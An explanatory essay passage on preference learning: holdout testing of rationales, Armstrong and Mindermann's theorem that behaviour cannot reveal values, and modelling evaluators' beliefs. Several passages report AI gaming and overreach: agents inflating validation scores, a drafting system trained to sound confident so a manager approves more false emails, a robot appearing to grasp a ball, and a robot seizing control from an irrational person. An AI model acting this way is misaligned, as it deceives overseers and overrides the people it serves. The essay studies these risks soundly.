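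This is good evidence that a search can use exact scores for three days without much harm, provided the agent can't score its own work. But a tenth of a competition's training data is usually far more than 100 examples, and these agents weren't trying to exploit the scores. In the study by Bertran, Roth and Wu described earlier, agents that were encouraged to exploit scores often produced inflated validation results.

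The evidence is less direct for prompts and rubrics. The overfitted prompts and the reward-model biases that failed a final, stricter check, both described earlier, suggest the same risk, but neither shows how quickly repeated use makes a small set of human verdicts unreliable as a test. The developer should assume that it happens quickly, because chance has a large effect on results with 100 drafts and a model can easily write new rationales.

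### When the verdicts come from one person

Most of the research assumes that anyone who runs out of test data can get more of the same. For the invented manager, 100 extra verdicts at two minutes each would take more than three hours. The verdicts she gives in her ordinary work take no extra time, but they represent all the mail only while she judges every draft. Once the system sends the drafts it predicts she would approve, she sees only the rest. The developer would then have to pick some drafts at random, including ones the system would have sent, for her to judge before they go out.

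She may also work out what he is testing. If many of the extra drafts are missing an apology, she may start to look for apologies, and her new verdicts will then favour A for a reason unrelated to her earlier approvals. As with the altered drafts, he should mix the extra drafts with ordinary ones and show her no rationale until he has finished.

The manager's standards may also drift. Hubis and colleagues acknowledge that their system assumes the data don't change over time. If a revised rationale scores 86% on the old drafts and 77% on new ones, the developer may have overfitted the old drafts, or the manager may have become stricter since. He can get some idea of which happened by scoring rationale A on the new drafts too. He wrote A before he saw any held-out results, so it can't be overfitted to them. If A's score also falls, the manager or the mail has probably changed. If only the revision's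 score falls, overfitting is more likely.

Drift also limits how long he can save verdicts. A sealed set from last year is safe from overfitting, but it only tests whether a rationale predicts what she would have approved then.

### A budget for the manager's verdicts

Suppose the developer has three months to improve A, and the manager judges five ordinary drafts a day whose verdicts he can use for testing. That gives him about 300 verdicts at no extra cost. He asks her for 100 more, at two minutes each:

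| Verdicts | When | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| The 200 already collected | Now | Writing and revising, with no restrictions |
| 40 extra, on the critic's drafts | Month 1 | Finding faults in A |
| 200 ordinary | Months 1 and 2 | Pass-or-fail test of up to five revisions |
| 60 extra, on drafts she has judged before | 20 each month | Checking for drift |
| 100 ordinary | Month 3 | One final score |

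He has seen three scores from the old held-out drafts, so he stops using them as a test and lets the language model read them. That doubles the number of drafts it can learn from. A colleague keeps the 200 new verdicts for testing and tells him only whether the result is a pass or a fail.

A revision has to beat A to pass, and with five attempts, each test has to meet a 1% level to keep the overall risk of accepting a revision that is really no better at 5%. If a revision disagrees with A on 30 of the 200 drafts, it must be right on at least 22 of them. A revision that is right on five out of six such drafts would improve A's accuracy by ten points and pass 95% of the time. One that is right on three out of four would improve it by 7.5 points and pass 67% of the time. Smaller improvements will usually fail. A's score is 78% and the noise ceiling is between 82% and 90%, so there may be no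 improvement large enough to find this way. If he has only a small change in mind, his extra verdicts would be more useful on drafts where the revision disagrees with A.

The repeated drafts help him detect a change in her standards, which would be hard to see in the scores. If A's score fell from 78% to 68% on the final 100 drafts, the drop would be only about 1.6 standard errors. But she normally gives a repeated draft the same verdict 82% of the time, so he would expect about 49 of the 60 verdicts to match. If only 40 matched, he could be fairly sure her standards had changed, and he should then give more weight to her recent verdicts than to older ones.

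In the third month, he scores the revision that passed, along with A, on 100 drafts that she judges after he has settled the wording. If the revision is right on 84 of them, he can report 84%, give or take about seven points. He doesn't then adjust a clause and score it again. If no revision passes, he keeps A and scores only A on the final drafts. He can then release the 200 test verdicts to the language model, but he needs a new set before he tries a sixth revision.

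## What accurate prediction leaves unsettled about values and mistakes

A rationale can pass every test described so far and still be a poor guide to which drafts should go out. In a variation on the invented example, without the apology rule, rationale D is that the manager approves drafts that sound confident. She approves "your refund will arrive on Friday" and rejects "your refund should arrive on Friday, though some banks take longer". Rationale D predicts her held-out verdicts as well as the noise ceiling allows, her verdict changes when the developer makes a hedged draft sound confident, and a skilled critic finds no counterexample.

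Then the system drafts a message telling a customer "your refund will arrive on Friday", but nobody has issued the refund. D implies that she will approve the draft, and she does. If she likes confident drafts only because she thinks they are accurate, her approval is a mistake that D correctly predicted.

### Reasons that explain and reasons that justify

Philosophers distinguish reasons that explain an action from reasons that would justify it. The manager approved the email because of its confident tone, but the reason that would justify approving it is that it is true and helps the customer.

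A confident tone and accuracy often go together. Suppose that 60 of every 100 drafts sound confident and 95% of these are accurate, compared with 70% of the 40 hedged drafts. Tone is then a useful sign of accuracy, and a busy manager could reasonably rely on it. But tone is sometimes misleading, and D provides no way to tell when.

All the earlier tests compare the verdict a rationale implies with the verdict the person gives. Even the altered cases, which can show that tone causes her approvals, don't show whether she is right to approve. A theorem shows that no number of her verdicts would be enough to reveal what she really cares about.

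### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied methods that infer what people want from what they do. They treat behaviour as the product of two things. A reward function r gives a number to each action in each situation, according to how much the person wants it. A planner p turns those wants into actions, and includes all her skill, biases and false beliefs. If y is what she does in every possible situation, then:

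p(r) = y

Approving a draft is a kind of behaviour, so y can stand for the manager's verdicts, as before. The observer sees y and wants to know her reward function, r. But any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces y, such as one that ignores the reward function and always outputs y. Her verdicts therefore rule out no reward function unless the observer assumes something about her planner.

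New drafts could distinguish the apology rule from the length rule in the earlier example, but further observation adds nothing here because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. They compare the result to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra assumption.

A wrong guess about a person's reward function can lead to a bad result. The gap between the best result a reward function allows and the result a system achieves is called regret. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever a system does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest possible. Observation doesn't exclude any reward function, so the system can't rule out that this one is the person's real one.

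Three ways of splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward function are always available, and Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate:

1. The person wants nothing, and her planner produces y regardless.
2. She wants exactly to do what she does. The reward is 1 for the action she takes and 0 for any other, and she always picks the action with the highest reward.
3. She wants to avoid doing what she does, and she always picks the worst action.

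The table applies these to the invented manager, after two more ordinary possibilities. All five rows imply the same verdict on every draft.

| What she wants | How she chooses | What a system serving that want would send |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate replies | Takes confidence for accuracy and picks the verdict that seems better | Accurate drafts |
| Inaccurate replies | Takes confidence for accuracy and picks the verdict that seems worse | Inaccurate drafts |
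| Nothing | Approves confident drafts from habit | Anything |
| To approve confident drafts and reject others | Picks the better verdict | Confident drafts |
| To reject confident drafts and approve others | Picks the worse verdict | Hedged drafts |

The fourth row looks the least strange of the three degenerate ones. A developer adopts it, perhaps without noticing, whenever he treats a rationale that predicts her approvals as a statement of what she values.

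### Why a preference for simplicity doesn't help

The second row seems absurd, and the natural response is to prefer the simplest account. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. This is an idealised version of the description length used earlier to penalise complicated rationales. Their argument runs as follows:

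1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function that fit the behaviour can compute the behaviour by applying one to the other. The behaviour is therefore hardly more complex than the simplest pair that fits it.
2. A short program can build each degenerate pair from the behaviour.
3. Each degenerate pair is therefore almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits.
4. A short program can also reverse both the wants and the way of choosing, which leaves the behaviour unchanged. A sensible pair and its reversal are therefore almost equally simple.
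5. The pair that people would consider sensible is probably much more complex than the degenerate ones.

If all five steps are right, searching for the simplest explanation will tend to find a degenerate pair, and simplicity will never clearly distinguish what someone wants from the opposite.

The fifth step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support by pointing out that a sensible account must specify each bias in detail. For example, people who hear an irrelevant number will offer prices closer to it, an effect called anchoring, and a full account would have to explain why the effect is stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that judgements of what is rational differ between cultures and even within one person, and that centuries of work have produced no simple method for separating goals from errors.

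These points are good evidence that the sensible pair is complicated, but for the argument to work, it must be more complicated than the simplest program that reproduces the person's behaviour. Her behaviour is complicated too, and the simplest program for it might contain her real goals and biases as parts. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly more complicated than the sensible one, and the fifth step would be false.

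The reversed pair would still be a problem, because the fourth step doesn't depend on the fifth. The two pairs are only "almost equally simple", so one can be more probable than the other. If the reversal takes ten extra bits, the original is about a thousand times more probable. More verdicts could eventually justify the clause about legal threats, but they can't change these odds, because a pair and its reversal predict every verdict equally well.

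Which of the two is shorter also depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that one could invent a language in which the sensible pair takes a single symbol and every other pair is enormously long. They therefore restrict their proof to languages in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign, are short. This restriction seems fair, since someone would already have to know the right answer to design a language that favours it. English may favour the right answer to some extent. "She wants accurate replies but trusts a confident tone" is easier to say than its reversal, presumably because the people who developed the vocabulary already shared assumptions about each other's goals.

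Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't avoid the problem either. Also penalising programs that take a long time to run doesn't rule out the first degenerate pair, because a planner that ignores the reward function runs about as fast as the behaviour itself. Penalising only the reward function favours the first pair, in which it is zero, while penalising only the planner favours the other two. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but a combination that uses the first pair in half of all situations and the second in the rest could still meet that requirement.

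Looking inside the person's head might help more. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong poker hand, but Bob bets as if his is stronger. She calls. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and judge from his behaviour that she will lose. If Alice were a program, an engineer could read whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. The engineer would still have to trust that a variable called "chance of winning" represented that chance, and nobody can yet read the manager's brain in this way.

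### Whether a rationale for approvals needs any of this

The developer can use D as it stands to predict the manager's approvals, without separating what she wants from her errors. The theorem assumes perfect prediction, so it can't be used to argue that prediction will fail.

Armstrong (2019) argues in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* that preferences are an interpretation others adopt for a purpose, not a fact about a person. He was answering a reader who thought that simplicity could at least distinguish a real person competently pursuing something good from one incompetently pursuing something bad. People predict each other better by imagining what others want, but he attributes this to the mental machinery that humans share. An AI system without it could predict people perfectly and conclude that they are fully rational, and in his view "It would not be wrong."

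That last claim is more controversial than the theorem. Someone can accept that behaviour alone doesn't reveal what the manager wants and still believe there is a fact about it, just as there is a fact about whether she has a headache. The developer has the same practical problem on either view, because he can't work out what she wants from her verdicts alone.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) also questions whether there is a reward function to find. It challenges the assumptions that people approximately maximise something, that a reward function can represent their preferences, and that preferences adequately represent their values. It emphasises that some values can't be measured on a common scale and that people construct preferences as they go. The choice-blindness experiments, in which people came to prefer a face they had first rejected, are consistent with the second point.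 If the manager has never settled how to weigh a reassuring answer against a cautious one, the developer may have to ask her to decide rather than try to discover what she already thinks.

### Adding assumptions about what counts as a mistake

People nonetheless judge each other's goals and errors all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that they must share normative assumptions. *Normative assumptions*, a blog post by Armstrong about regret in the everyday sense, defines them as assumptions that distinguish between two accounts of a person's goals and errors when both imply the same behaviour. Observation can't confirm these assumptions, so he treats them as part of the definition of what a person wants.

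His example is someone who receives either a sword or an iPhone at random, and says she is happy if she gets the sword and unhappy if she gets the iPhone. Without further assumptions, this doesn't show which she prefers, since she might simply like saying those words on those occasions. If we assume that expressions of regret are truthful, she prefers the sword. She could still have meant to lie about this and failed. But if she also tries to get the sword whenever she can, simplicity gives us some reason to reject that explanation, because it requires a more complicated planner that is competent at getting swords but hopeless at lying.

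When the customer complains about the missing refund, the manager in the example might say, "I should never have let that go out." If the developer takes her regret at face value, it favours the first row of the table, in which she wants accurate replies. He is now letting her say which approvals were mistakes, whereas when he asked her to endorse a rationale, he wanted to know what had caused her approvals, which people often get wrong.

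However, her expressions of regret are not always reliable. She may express regret only because her director is in the room, just as people thank a relative for an unwanted present. Each exception complicates the assumption, and asking people which expressions of regret are sincere doesn't solve the problem, because their answers may be unreliable too. A second *Normative assumptions* post makes this point about training any system on statements that people have labelled as lies or half-truths, since the labels are also human statements.

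In the second post, Armstrong also suggests that when we call a decision rational or irrational, we are mainly judging what shouldn't have affected it. He imagines three sales in which the buyer's offer changes in the same way. In the first, the buyer has just heard a random number. In the second, the seller has insulted or complimented him, and in the third this happens in a public broadcast. Armstrong calls the first change a bias and the last perfectly rational, with the second somewhere between. A liking for confident tone is equally hard to classify. It is a mistake if it leads the manager to believe a false date, but a worried customer may be better off with a firm answer if it is true.

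*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic and a pessimistic case for how many such assumptions an AI system would need. In the optimistic case, people label a few biases and the system learns the rest from psychology papers and fiction. In the pessimistic case, biases and preferences are so entangled that the system goes wrong wherever labels are missing. It could read every psychology paper and learn only that people write such things. Armstrong does not say which case is more likely.

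In a comment on that post, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people approve with what they do, because the same preferences lie behind both but the biases may differ. The developer in the invented example could compare the drafts the manager approves with the replies she writes herself. If she checks the order and says when a date is uncertain in her own emails, her approval of unfounded confidence in the system's drafts looks more like a mistake. This comparison still assumes that she wants the same thing in both roles, but it requires less of the developer than deciding for himself which of her approvals are errors.

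### Modelling what the person believed

The manager's approval of the false refund date makes sense if she believed the date. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes using such beliefs to interpret feedback. It cites an experiment in which people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball by judging videos of its attempts. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but people gave positive feedback because they believed it was grasping the ball. A system that accounted for this belief could infer that they wanted the ball grasped, instead of learning to put the hand in front of it.

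Lang and Forré describe each case by a list of features. Let λᵢ be how strongly the case really has feature i, εᵢ how strongly the evaluator believes it does, and vᵢ how much she values it. Then:

true worth = Σ λᵢvᵢ

her rating = Σ εᵢvᵢ

If the developer knows every λ and ε, he can work backwards from her ratings to her values and then calculate the true worth of each case to her. Ambiguity remains if a change to her values would leave all her ratings the same but alter the true worth of some case. Lang and Forré call the model of her beliefs complete when no such change exists.

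In one example, someone rates four pieces of code, one of which has a security flaw that she doesn't notice. Because she never knowingly rates a flaw, her ratings fit any view of flaws, and a system could conclude that she likes them. Adding a fifth piece with a flaw she does notice removes the ambiguity, even though she still misses the first flaw.

Suppose the invented manager rates drafts instead of just approving them, and cares only about accuracy and a confident tone. She gives 4 to a confident draft that she believes is accurate, although its date is wrong, and 0 to a hedged draft that she wrongly believes is inaccurate. The developer learns from these ratings only that accuracy and confidence together are worth 4 points to her. He then shows her another confident draft with the order record beside it. She sees that the draft's date is wrong and gives it 1. So confidence is worth 1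 point to her and accuracy is worth 3. By her own values, the first draft deserved 1 and the hedged draft 3, so her original ratings put them in the wrong order.

The calculation assumes that her only errors are in what she believes. If she also overvalued confidence on drafts she fully understood, the method would count that error as one of her values. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem therefore still applies, but Lang and Forré have replaced an unlimited choice of planners with a specific assumption that the developer can examine.

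He also has to know what she believed. Lang and Forré consider it unrealistic to know this exactly, so they look for a more flexible model that can represent every combination of values and ratings that the true one allows. If that model is complete, it also gives the right answer. They suggest building one from the internal features of large AI models, but their paper is theoretical and the proposal is preliminary. A very flexible model can also be useless. A model with "goodness" as its only feature would fit any ratings, but the developer would already need to know how good each draft was to use it.

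### Settling for a partial answer

Research since Armstrong and Mindermann has also measured how much uncertainty remains once someone assumes a particular planner. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) does this for the field's most common models of behaviour. It also gives exact conditions for how far a person's behaviour can depart from each model before the model leads to false conclusions about what she wants. These results narrow the possibilities for someone who can defend a model, but they can't show that the manager fits one.

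Some of the remaining uncertainty is harmless. Doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change which action is best. Even when the possibilities differ in ways that matter, a developer can often act without choosing between them. Suppose the manager either wants accurate replies or likes confidence for its own sake. The developer can send a draft that is both confident and accurate without knowing which is true. He needs to ask her about drafts that are confident but wrong, or accurate but hedged, because the right decision then depends on what she values. He has still used a normative assumption to exclude the stranger rows of the table, but few people would dispute that assumption.

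### When a forecast is enough

The developer needs only D to estimate how many drafts the manager will approve next week, or to put the likely rejections at the top of her queue. It doesn't matter for these uses whether her liking for confidence is a value or a mistake, because she will still judge every draft. Prediction is also enough for a system that sends drafts in her place, if the aim is only to do what she would have done. The system will repeat her errors, but the company may accept that if it was content with her decisions.

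Training the drafting system to satisfy D is different, because it can lead the manager to approve more inaccurate drafts. With the invented figures above, she approves 60 of every 100 drafts, and three of those are inaccurate. Suppose training makes every draft sound confident but none more accurate. She now approves all 100, of which 15 are inaccurate, because 12 of the 40 that used to be hedged are wrong. D still predicts every verdict. Armstrong and Mindermann would say that the system has overridden her preferences, by which they mean that it has put her in situations where her behaviour serves her goals badly.

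A system that acts on an account of the manager's values can go wrong in the opposite direction, by overruling her. Armstrong and Mindermann note that a robot that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from that person, and that their mathematics does not yet account for self-determination. If the developer decides that the manager's approvals of confident drafts are mistakes, he could have the system overrule her. It would be better to show her the order record beside each draft and let her judge again. This would correct her belief about the date without requiring him to be right about everything else she values.

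That remedy fails when the manager can't assess the facts even with the record in front of her. Suppose a customer asks how a refund affects his tax, and she knows nothing about tax. D correctly predicts that she will approve a confident answer, but her approval is no evidence that the answer is right. The developer needs to know that she wants correct tax advice, which he can't learn from her verdict on this draft. He also needs someone who understands tax to check the answer.
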